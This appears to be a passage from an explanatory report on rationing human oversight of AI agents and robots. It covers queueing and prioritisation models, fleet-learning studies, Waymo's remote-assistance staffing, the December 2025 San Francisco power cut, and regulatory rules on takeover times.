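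### Answers of unpredictable length

Erlang's formula assumes a particular spread of answer times, with many short ones and a few long ones. For a single overseer, or a team treated as one, a more general formula is

W = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × t,

where c² is the variance of the answer times divided by the square of their mean. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use it to show how AI assistance can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue.

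Suppose an engineer gets eight questions an hour and spends exactly 5 minutes on each, so the mean wait is 5 minutes. Agents then start attaching a recommended answer, which the engineer can check in 2 minutes. But one recommendation in 20 is wrong, gets past the check and takes another 40 minutes to repair. The engineer's average time per question falls to 4 minutes, but the mean wait rises to 13 because other questions have to wait during the occasional repair.

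If the engineer was already close to overload, the lower average can still be worth the extra variability. An overloaded engineer gets relief only if checking plus expected repairs takes less time than answering unaided.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer has good reason to check less. Each minute spent on one request delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, the best policy in their model is to let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked. Their model is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a long queue would weaken oversight even if reviewers never got tired.

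### Requests that arrive together

The company's three engineers spend half their time on questions, and an agent normally waits about a minute to reach one. If a shared password expires and all 60 agents ask for help at once, the engineers need two hours to answer them at six minutes each, and the average agent waits 57 minutes. One answer would settle all 60 requests, so software that groups requests with the same cause would help more than hiring a fourth engineer. Grouping helps less if each agent needs separate attention, as when a power cut strands robotaxis across a city.

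Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a service in which requests always come in batches. When a driverless car meets a confusing situation, it calls a remote centre, which simulates many ways the next moments could unfold and gives each one to a different operator, so the car has an instruction ready for whichever outcome happens. A larger batch is safer because it covers more possibilities or has several people check the same one, but it needs more staff.

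The number of operators calculated to keep the chance of running out of capacity to 0.1% grows in exact proportion to the batch size, but more slowly than the number of calls. Treating the requests in a batch as if they had arrived separately always leads to too few staff. By a rough approximation, if overseers have an average of 80 requests in progress, 101 overseers are enough 99% of the time when requests arrive singly. When requests arrive in tens, the same amount of work takes 129 overseers.

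Their driverless-taxi curves show the required staff for batches of 100, 250 and 500 one-minute tasks. They assumed that each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year, as in New York, and needs help every 5,205 miles, the rate GM Cruise reported for its 2018 tests in San Francisco. Very small fleets need more operators than taxis. A fleet of 1,000 taxis needs at most one operator per taxi, even with batches of 500, and larger fleets need far fewer per taxi.

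A thousand taxis would make about 23 calls in the busier of the day's two shifts. With one operator per taxi, each operator would be busy for about 12 minutes of the shift, and nearly all the staff would be there in case a batch of calls arrived.

Across a whole city, random fluctuations in the number of calls average out. If all 9.3 million vehicles in the New York area were driverless and needed help as rarely as Waymo's test cars did in 2018, batches of 100 would need about 2,700 operators at the busiest hour. Those operators would be busy 87% of the time. Minneapolis has less than half the traffic of Los Angeles but would need 54% as many operators. These calculations still assume that cars need help independently, so they don't cover a fault that stops thousands of cars at once.

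### Which request goes first

When several requests are waiting, somebody has to choose the order. Suppose one engineer has three questions to answer.

| Question | Arrived | Minutes to answer | Agents held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which database layout to use | First | 20 | 1 |
| Whether to approve a release | Second | 5 | 10 |
| Whether to delete an old table | Third | 10 | 2 |

If the engineer answers the requests in order of arrival, the agents wait a total of 340 minutes, because ten of them are queued behind the layout question. This rule is easy to apply and guarantees every agent a turn, but it ignores urgency.

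Another rule is to divide each request's cost of delay per minute by the number of minutes it takes to answer, and start with the highest result. The release scores 10/5 = 2, the deletion 0.2 and the layout 0.05. In that order, agents wait a total of 115 minutes, the minimum possible. Researchers call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay per minute and μ is the number of requests an overseer can answer per minute.

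The rule assumes that each minute of delay is equally bad. Suppose a scheduled job will delete the old table in 12 minutes unless the engineer stops it. Under the cμ order, the engineer decides about the table after 15 minutes, three minutes too late. Content moderation has a similar problem. A harmful post does damage in proportion to its views, so reviewing a post that is about to spread is more urgent than reviewing one that nearly everyone who will see it has already seen. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) notes that views follow an uncertain path over time, which violates the assumptions of an earlier extension of the rule, and proposes a replacement.

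The third rule puts the riskiest request first. Here the engineer would start with the deletion, and agents would wait a total of 205 minutes. An agent that has stopped to ask can't delete anything while it waits, so its question may be important without being urgent. Ordering by risk makes more sense for machines that keep moving while they wait.

Both the cμ rule and risk ordering can leave a request unanswered forever. Ten overseers who take 3 minutes per request can answer 200 an hour. If agents send 190 high-risk and 20 low-risk requests an hour, the overseers answer only ten of the low-risk ones each hour, and after eight hours 80 are waiting. If high-risk requests stay at 200 an hour or more, the agent that asked about the layout never gets an answer.

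*ZeroGate* (2026) suggests raising a request's priority as it ages, or reserving some capacity for older requests, though it doesn't test either. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a comparable safeguard in a system for Facebook's moderators, where each queue of posts can have a fixed percentage of the reviewers' attention so that none is neglected. Within each queue, posts rank by predicted views, predicted severity and review time, much as in the cμ rule. *QUEST* (2021), which presents Facebook's simulator of these queues, likens posts to incoming calls and reviewers to call-centre staff.

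No ordering helps if requests arrive faster than people can answer them. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models the backlog of a team of coding agents as

backlog = max(0, previous backlog + new requests − requests answered),

updated in each work period. In this model, agents also escalate more often as the quality of the code declines, so a team that falls behind on maintenance gets more questions too. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level. Beyond it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the example with 210 requests an hour, pausing a twentieth of the agents would be enough to stop the backlog from growing.

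### When agents can help themselves

These rules take the queue as given, but an agent can sometimes find an answer elsewhere or do other work while it waits. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask the one person they share. That person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that finds the answer first can withdraw its question.

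An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The cμ ordering is optimal when only the person can supply the answers, the agents have no other work left, and every answer takes equally long. In general, though, scoring each question separately isn't enough to find the best order.

Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing a person, and use those figures to choose what every agent does next. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's total cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with language-model agents doing procurement. But the method requires the probability that each search will succeed, and its model assumes that people always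 answer correctly.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies services such as customer support, where a chatbot handles requests first. It does not assume that the designer knows in advance how well the chatbot and the staff perform, so the system has to learn this while deciding how much to automate and how to divide the staff among queues.

### Fleets that learn from their overseers

In robotics, an answer can also reduce the number of later requests, because every robot in the fleet can learn from it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines which robots people should help in such a fleet. The N robots share one control policy, and each of M people can help one robot at a time. A person either takes over the controls, which yields training data, or resets a robot that has failed and can't continue.

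They measure success by the return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × (total reward earned by all robots) / (1 + total time people spent helping).

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the researchers counted human time in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 1,000 tasks using 20,000 steps of human time, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 201, or about 0.5. Halving the human time would roughly double the return.

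The measure doesn't count the time supervisors spend waiting for a request, which an employer still has to pay for. It can also be erratic early on, when people have given so little help that the denominator is close to 1.

The method gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends free people to the highest-scoring robots that have no helper. A person stays with a robot for at least five steps, to avoid constant switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help even if someone is free. The preferred ordering puts robots that have failed first, then those that are most uncertain, then those most likely to fail soon. The method estimates uncertainty by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measuring how much the copies disagree. At the very start, the ordering ignores failed robots so that people can teach instead of repeatedly picking up robots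 that will fall over again.

The researchers tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were trained programs, on three tasks: a two-legged robot walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. During training, the preferred ordering completed more tasks than every alternative and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. The researchers then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with simulated supervisors only resetting failed robots.

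| How supervisors gave help during training | Two-legged | Four-legged | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| To robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| To uncertain robots first, then failed ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| To failed robots, then uncertain, then at risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program controls every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Giving help at random took about as much human time as the preferred ordering, and the robots learned the hand task better. Hoque and colleagues suggest that on a task this hard, resetting failed robots first only gives them more chances to fail. The ordering made good use of people during training, but much of the lasting improvement came from giving the robots plenty of help, regardless of which ones received it.

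The researchers tried 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors on the two walking tasks, and the return on human effort was highest with ten. Going from 25 to 50 barely increased the number of completed tasks. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets because robots failed faster than one person could get to them, which is equivalent to a utilisation above 100%.

In a physical test, four robot arms pushed cubes to target positions while two people helped. One helper might steer an arm over the internet while the other moved a stuck cube by hand. Over three trials of 250 steps, the preferred ordering again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. One reason is that people push a cube in several good ways, so the copies of the policy disagree even when any of their choices would work. Disagreement is therefore a poor sign that a robot needs help. The researchers also acted as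 the helpers themselves, and their model assumes that people understand a robot's situation instantly and switch between robots without delay.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addresses supervisors who do the same task in different ways. Its policy scores every possible action, so it can rate several actions as good without averaging them into a bad one. For example, a robot that has seen people pass an obstacle on the left and on the right should not drive straight into it. The method trains two copies of the policy and measures how much their full ranges of good actions differ, instead of comparing a single choice from each.

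With four different supervisor programs on a simulated cube-stacking task, the fleet completed an average of 27 tasks, compared with 7 for the earlier approach, and its return on human effort was 7.8 instead of 2.3. In a physical test with four robots and two people, the return was 4.5 times that of the alternatives. The new policy learns from people who differ, but it treats them as interchangeable when assigning them to robots.

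### Matching requests to expertise

Overseers also differ in what they know. Suppose Ana gets 95% of security questions and 90% of billing questions right, while Ben gets 60% and 85% right, and each has time for one more question today. If a billing question arrives first and goes to Ana because she is the better expert, Ben has to take the security question that comes next, and together they can expect 1.5 right answers. If Ben takes the billing question and Ana takes the security question, they can expect 1.8.

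*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns cases to fraud analysts. A single model learns from past cases how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. It needs only one analyst's answer per past case, so a company can train it on ordinary work records. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimizing the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, for example when analysts take holidays.

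The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank-account applications that a first model had flagged as possible fraud, with nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier sharing the cases. They varied the number of flagged cases and the relative cost of rejecting an honest customer and accepting a fraudulent one. In one typical setting, the error cost per 100 cases was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 when each case went to the best analyst who still had time, and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

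DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4% and significantly beat the best-available-analyst method in five of six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. In that setting and one other, the model couldn't predict which analysts would be right on which cases.

The gain is probably smaller when requests come one at a time. DeCCaF assigns requests only once it has a full batch, but an agent that asks a billing question at 9 a.m. needs an answer before the day's security questions are known. The system would have to predict how many security questions will come, or reserve some of Ana's time for them.

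### Keeping scarce experts free

Bartolucci and Vivo recommend measuring a team's capacity by its scarcest layer, such as the senior reviewers, rather than by headcount. A team can look half idle while every difficult question waits for one person.

Suppose one of the ten overseers is the only person who can answer security questions, and six of the 160 requests an hour are about security. If this expert also takes ordinary requests but gives security questions priority, and is busy 80% of the time like everyone else, a security question waits about 3.4 minutes. If the expert takes only security questions, that wait falls to 1.3 minutes, but the other nine overseers must then handle the remaining 154 requests an hour, which wait 1.3 minutes instead of about 0.6.

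Each hour, the reserve cuts the total wait for security questions by about 13 minutes and adds more than 100 minutes to the total wait for the rest. It is therefore worthwhile only if delaying a security question does at least eight times as much harm as delaying an ordinary one. That could easily be true if a security question means an attack is under way, but probably not if it concerns next month's password policy.

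A compromise is to let the expert take ordinary requests only when a certain number are waiting. This keeps the expert available most of the time and uses some of the idle hours when the others need help. Alves and colleagues point out that a system may send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some cases at random, so that managers can compare people fairly and the system can detect changes in someone's skills. The random cases also use expert time, so their share has to be small.

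## Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis are the largest public test of rationed human help. They carry passengers without a human driver, and when they get stuck they call on a small staff shared by the whole fleet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading operator in the United States. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

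### From the car's request to its decision

In remote assistance, a person advises the car, which drives itself. Based on the descriptions in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and Goodall's *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020), a request goes through four steps.

1. The car meets a situation it is unsure about, such as a traffic light with no power, and sends a specific question. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests.
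2. An agent sees video or still images from the car, along with its position and sensor data.
3. The agent sends advice, such as a confirmation that the car may cross or a path around an obstacle.
4. The car uses the advice or rejects it, and does all the steering and braking itself.

Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests for help before anyone responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, which summarizes a letter from Waymo to the Senate. If so, a count of requests would greatly overstate the human agents' work.

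Robotaxis can reject a remote assistant's advice, which is supposed to protect passengers from bad answers. Seven companies told Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it points to a weakness in the safeguard. Although a car could easily reject advice to drive into a wall, if it asked for help because it couldn't judge what the bus was doing, it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

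In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Nearly all the companies told Markey that their assistants don't do this, but Tesla allows it as a last resort. In its letter, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, Tesla calls it "the final escalation maneuver". According to TechSpot, an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only Waymo's US-based emergency team can move a stopped car.

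Remote driving also takes more of a person's time. Moving a car half a mile at 10 mph occupies an operator for three minutes, while confirming that a junction is clear may take a few seconds.

### What 70 agents can do for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, so if every car is running, agents can spend at most 1.4 minutes per hour helping each one, on average.

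In practice, some cars are always parked. Four million miles a week is about 190 miles per car per day, which takes roughly 14 hours at the average speed Goodall gives for San Francisco's main streets. Over those hours, the maximum rises to about 2.4 minutes of help per hour of driving, or 4% of the time a car spends on the road, assuming the agents never pause. The suspicion that people secretly drive the cars remotely is therefore wrong, at least for Waymo.

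You can't tell from the ratio how often the cars ask for help. If the agents are busy half the time, they could be answering 4,200 half-minute questions an hour (1.4 per car) or 420 five-minute questions (one per car every seven hours). The 70 also include the emergency team, which deals with police and crashes. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces an industry consortium's list of seven kinds of remote work, among them dispatching, customer support and talking to firefighters. Comparing two companies' staffing means little unless both count the same kinds of work.

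An average also hides the peaks, and no staffing figure can show how often the answers are right.

Waymo has 70 people on duty for this work at a time, though some news coverage treated that number as the total it employs for the work. Keeping 70 people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes nearly 300 full-time employees.

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To keep February's ratio of cars to agents, Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty for 4,000 cars and 467 for 20,000. With only 70 agents on duty, each would now serve about 57 cars. A larger pool of agents needs proportionally less spare capacity, so each agent could serve somewhat more cars without making the cars wait longer.

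Remote assistance staffing has to scale with miles driven rather than rides, because an empty car can get stuck too. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in California in September, and that its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

Markey's report gives no staffing numbers for the other six companies, but it shows that only Waymo uses assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Tesla (2026), a competitor, criticised Waymo and told a California regulator that its own operators all work in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the state requires remote operators to hold US licences. Goodall's 2020 review of the state's testing rules found that they required a licence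 but didn't specify from which country.

### What companies have to disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene to help their cars. Markey argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are, and has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. He also announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistants and require companies to report on them (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

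Markey's report doesn't record the companies' reasons for refusing, but Waymo has given reasons for withholding a related number in California. The state's Public Utilities Commission makes robotaxi companies report "stoppage events", which are stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many occurred during a recent power cut, and according to The Voice of San Francisco it called the number a trade secret. Three weeks later it published the number but still claimed confidentiality for its regular reports.

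In its filing, Waymo (2026) also objects that the count is misleading, because only an expert reviewing each stop can tell whether the car needed help, and the total may include cars held up by traffic. This is a fair criticism. The measure also leaves out every request that an agent answers within two minutes, so it reflects slow help more than how often cars ask.

A count of interventions alone could mislead, because a company could lower it by making its cars ask for help less often, and a car that asks before crossing a dark junction may be safer than one that doesn't. This is a reason to publish waiting times and outcomes along with the count, but the companies published none of the three for their fleets.

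Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies do have to report crashes, and a letter from his office mentions a 30-second window for these reports, so that a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before it.

California requires more. Besides the stoppage reports, Goodall says companies testing cars there must report disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the software gives up control. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also requires a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). These rules don't show the public how often a robotaxi carrying passengers asks for help.

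### Whether 19,000 people could support all US driving

In a 2020 paper, transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if every car drove itself, assuming one request for help per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request.

The estimate starts with 25.3 million cars on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday. Goodall applied the Erlang formula from the previous section and allowed only about one request in 11,000 to wait. The operators work 12-hour shifts, and Goodall doubled their number to allow for days off, so half of them, about 9,500, would work on any given day, roughly 5,600 of them on the day shift. At the busiest hour, each would serve about 4,500 moving cars.

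The 397-hour figure is based on Waymo's 2018 tests in California, when its cars drove 17,847 kilometres per disengagement. Goodall used disengagements for lack of a better measure of how often cars need help, and the result depends heavily on this choice. He warned that future cars might ask for help more often.

| Hours of driving between requests | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
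|---|---|---|---|
| 397 (Waymo's tests, 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 44 (Waymo's tests, 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 10 | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1,444,296 |
| 1 | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |

The target for prompt answers hardly matters by comparison. Making it ten million times stricter added only 6.3% to the staff.

If Waymo's 3,000 cars each asked for help once every 397 hours and each answer took five minutes, they would keep less than one agent busy on average, and six on duty would meet Goodall's target, but Waymo had 70. The emergency team's other duties and spare capacity for busy hours may explain part of the difference, but the cars probably also ask much more often than they disengaged in tests. For example, a driverless car may stop at a dark traffic light to ask for confirmation when a test driver could have let it go.

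Staffing the whole country at Waymo's ratio, with Goodall's shifts, would take about two million operators, roughly a hundred times the estimate. For comparison, Goodall counts 4.4 million Americans who drive for a living. Two million is probably too high, since a national pool would need far less spare capacity than Waymo's. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes, but the companies won't disclose the frequency of requests.

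Goodall also tested an emergency by adding a million cars to the busiest hour. On the day shift, 16% of requests had to wait, for less than a second on average. On the night shift, 57% had to wait, for an average of eight seconds. But the test assumed that each car would still request help only once every 397 hours, while in a real emergency the cars already on the road may all start requesting it.

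The estimate leaves little room for a surge in requests, because the day shift has only about 280 more operators than its average workload requires. If a blackout made 10,000 cars, or one in 2,500 of those on the road, each ask one extra five-minute question at the busiest hour, clearing the backlog would take about three hours. Goodall acknowledges this problem in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which calculates that if every car moving in Boston needed a remote driver at once, there would be 147,000 requests for a national staff of 19,072.

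### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to cross, and they wait for an answer.

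The sequence below combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records of the city's emergency services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are out, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
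| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts sending cars back to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and some cars stand at dark junctions waiting |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
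| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two per car. Some coverage misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two, but the city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

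Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the cars' delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests, though the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and hadn't adapted them to a larger one. If about 70 human agents were on duty, as in February, and all 829 cars had asked a one-minute question at once, answering them would have taken about 12 minutes, even with no requests from other cities. The requests didn't all come at once, but each delayed car could also block others, which might then need help too.

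City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the official summary of a city hearing in March, SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that the surge of requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. A company should keep some staff free for requests such as a call about a blocked ambulance, however many cars are waiting at junctions.

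The city says emergency calls rose about 40% that day, and that the large majority had nothing to do with Waymo or other driverless cars. But it identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and believes busy staff did not record many more.

Waymo could have taken its cars off the road sooner. *Fortune* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who called the episode an "operational management failure". At the hearing, Waymo's managers said that they had let passengers finish their trips, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when the power would return. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Tesla pointed out that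 its cars in the city had completed every ride that day, but each of those cars had its own human driver overseeing it.

Waymo has since built an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that its product director told the city's supervisors the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. One message replaces hundreds of identical answers, but it also removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars judge dark junctions well without one. Waymo presents the 7,000 crossings as evidence that they do, but it hasn't published how many followed a human agent's confirmation.

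An earthquake would be harder to handle this way, because cars would need help with different problems, such as blocked roads, gas leaks and evacuations, and no single message could answer them all. Waymo would need more people on duty within minutes. At the hearing, its managers described "dynamic systems" for adding staff when demand rises, but they wouldn't say how many agents they had added since the blackout.

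## When help arrives late

A robotaxi or coding agent may ask the right question and still get the answer too late to use it. The takeover time budget is the time between a request for help and the moment when help is needed. Someone has to send the request, notice it, understand the situation, decide, and act or reply, and all of this has to fit within the budget B:

send + notice + understand + decide + act ≤ B.

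Suppose a driverless car at 30 mph detects a blocked lane 100 metres ahead, which it will reach in about 7.5 seconds. A remote operator's screen shows the scene after 0.2 seconds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the request, 4 to understand the scene and 1 to decide, and the reply takes another 0.2. The total is 8.4 seconds, so the advice arrives almost a second too late. In practice the car would brake, giving the operator more time.

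Late help is usually useless because it can no longer change the decision, and it can do harm if the car acts on it anyway. An operator may correctly report that a junction is clear, but three seconds later a bus may have pulled out. The car can reject an outdated answer, like any other bad advice, only if it can detect for itself that the answer is wrong.

### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence comes from drivers of partly automated cars. The car asks the driver to take over, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

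In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds. Much of this gap comes from how much time drivers had rather than how fast they could move. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so the 2.72-second average across experiments is a poor guide to how quickly a driver can take over in an emergency.

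Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to response time, and having taken over once before in the same experiment shortened it by a second. In a handful of studies, people responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

A quick response can also be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with short budgets braked or swerved dangerously. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with a budget of three seconds but most safely with seven, and another in which drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds.

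A time budget that suits the average driver is too short for many others. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation of the drivers' response times was 9.3 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, the skewed curve typical of human reaction times, about 40% of the drivers needed more than 20 seconds, 12% more than 30 and 4% more than 40. These estimates show how far the slow drivers were from the mean, but they aren't failure rates, because the drivers would have hurried if the countdown had been shorter.

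The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't establish a safe budget for everyone. A longer budget helps slow drivers but not sleeping ones, so the car also needs a fallback.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles that asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Even the fastest average takeover in the 129 studies took longer than either warning allowed.

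### Operators who start with no view of the scene

A remote operator may know nothing about a car until it requests help, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone at least knows which road they are on. In the process that experts described in interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the car notifies the operator while already manoeuvring to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and takes over only once the car is safe, usually at a standstill. Stopping first gives the operator far more time than the few seconds available in a moving car.

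*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) points out that even a connected remote operator can't feel the slope of the road or the car's acceleration, and has trouble judging its speed. The paper favors having operators give commands and leave the driving to the car.

The engineering body SAE defines remote assistance as advice for a car that "encounters a situation it cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) objects that such a situation could already involve unreasonable risk. A car that asks for help only when it can't cope asks too late, unless it can still stop safely without an answer.

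### What the latency figures show

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, including their average and worst-case latency. The table gives one-way times in milliseconds, and a dash means the senator's report has no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
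| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | declined | declined |

At 30 mph, a car covers 4 metres in 300 milliseconds and 6.7 metres in 500. This is a serious problem for a remote driver, because every correction is based on an old picture. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much for remote assistance, where the car steers itself.

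For a stationary car waiting for advice, a quarter of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person needs to understand the scene. It matters even less when nobody is free to answer, as in the San Francisco power cut. The figures cover only the sending step, so a company could have low latency and still leave its cars waiting for minutes. They are also the companies' own estimates, and the averages don't show the slow messages that cause the harm.

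Several companies said their cars are often designed to stop, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach an operator in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get to the side of the road without the operator's guidance.

### A fixed wait, then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what happens when a car is keeping its lane without the driver's input and the driver doesn't respond. It covers driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and physically separate opposing traffic.

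1. The car issues a "transition demand", with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops.
2. After at most 4 seconds, the car makes the warning stronger, and adds vibration if it hasn't already.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach.
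4. The system then switches itself off, and the car won't move again until a person drives it.

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally aim for, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop before an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, so it has to ask at least 520 metres ahead. The calculation assumes the car holds its speed during the wait, though it may slow down.

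For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, the car has to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, which could be when it is much closer than 520 metres. The car must keep driving safely during the ten seconds it waits, but the driver may need longer. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. Drivers who respond slowly can still take over while the car is braking.

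The regulation requires the system to check for sleeping drivers before the car needs help. The system must have detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't react to 15 seconds of warnings, it issues a transition demand.

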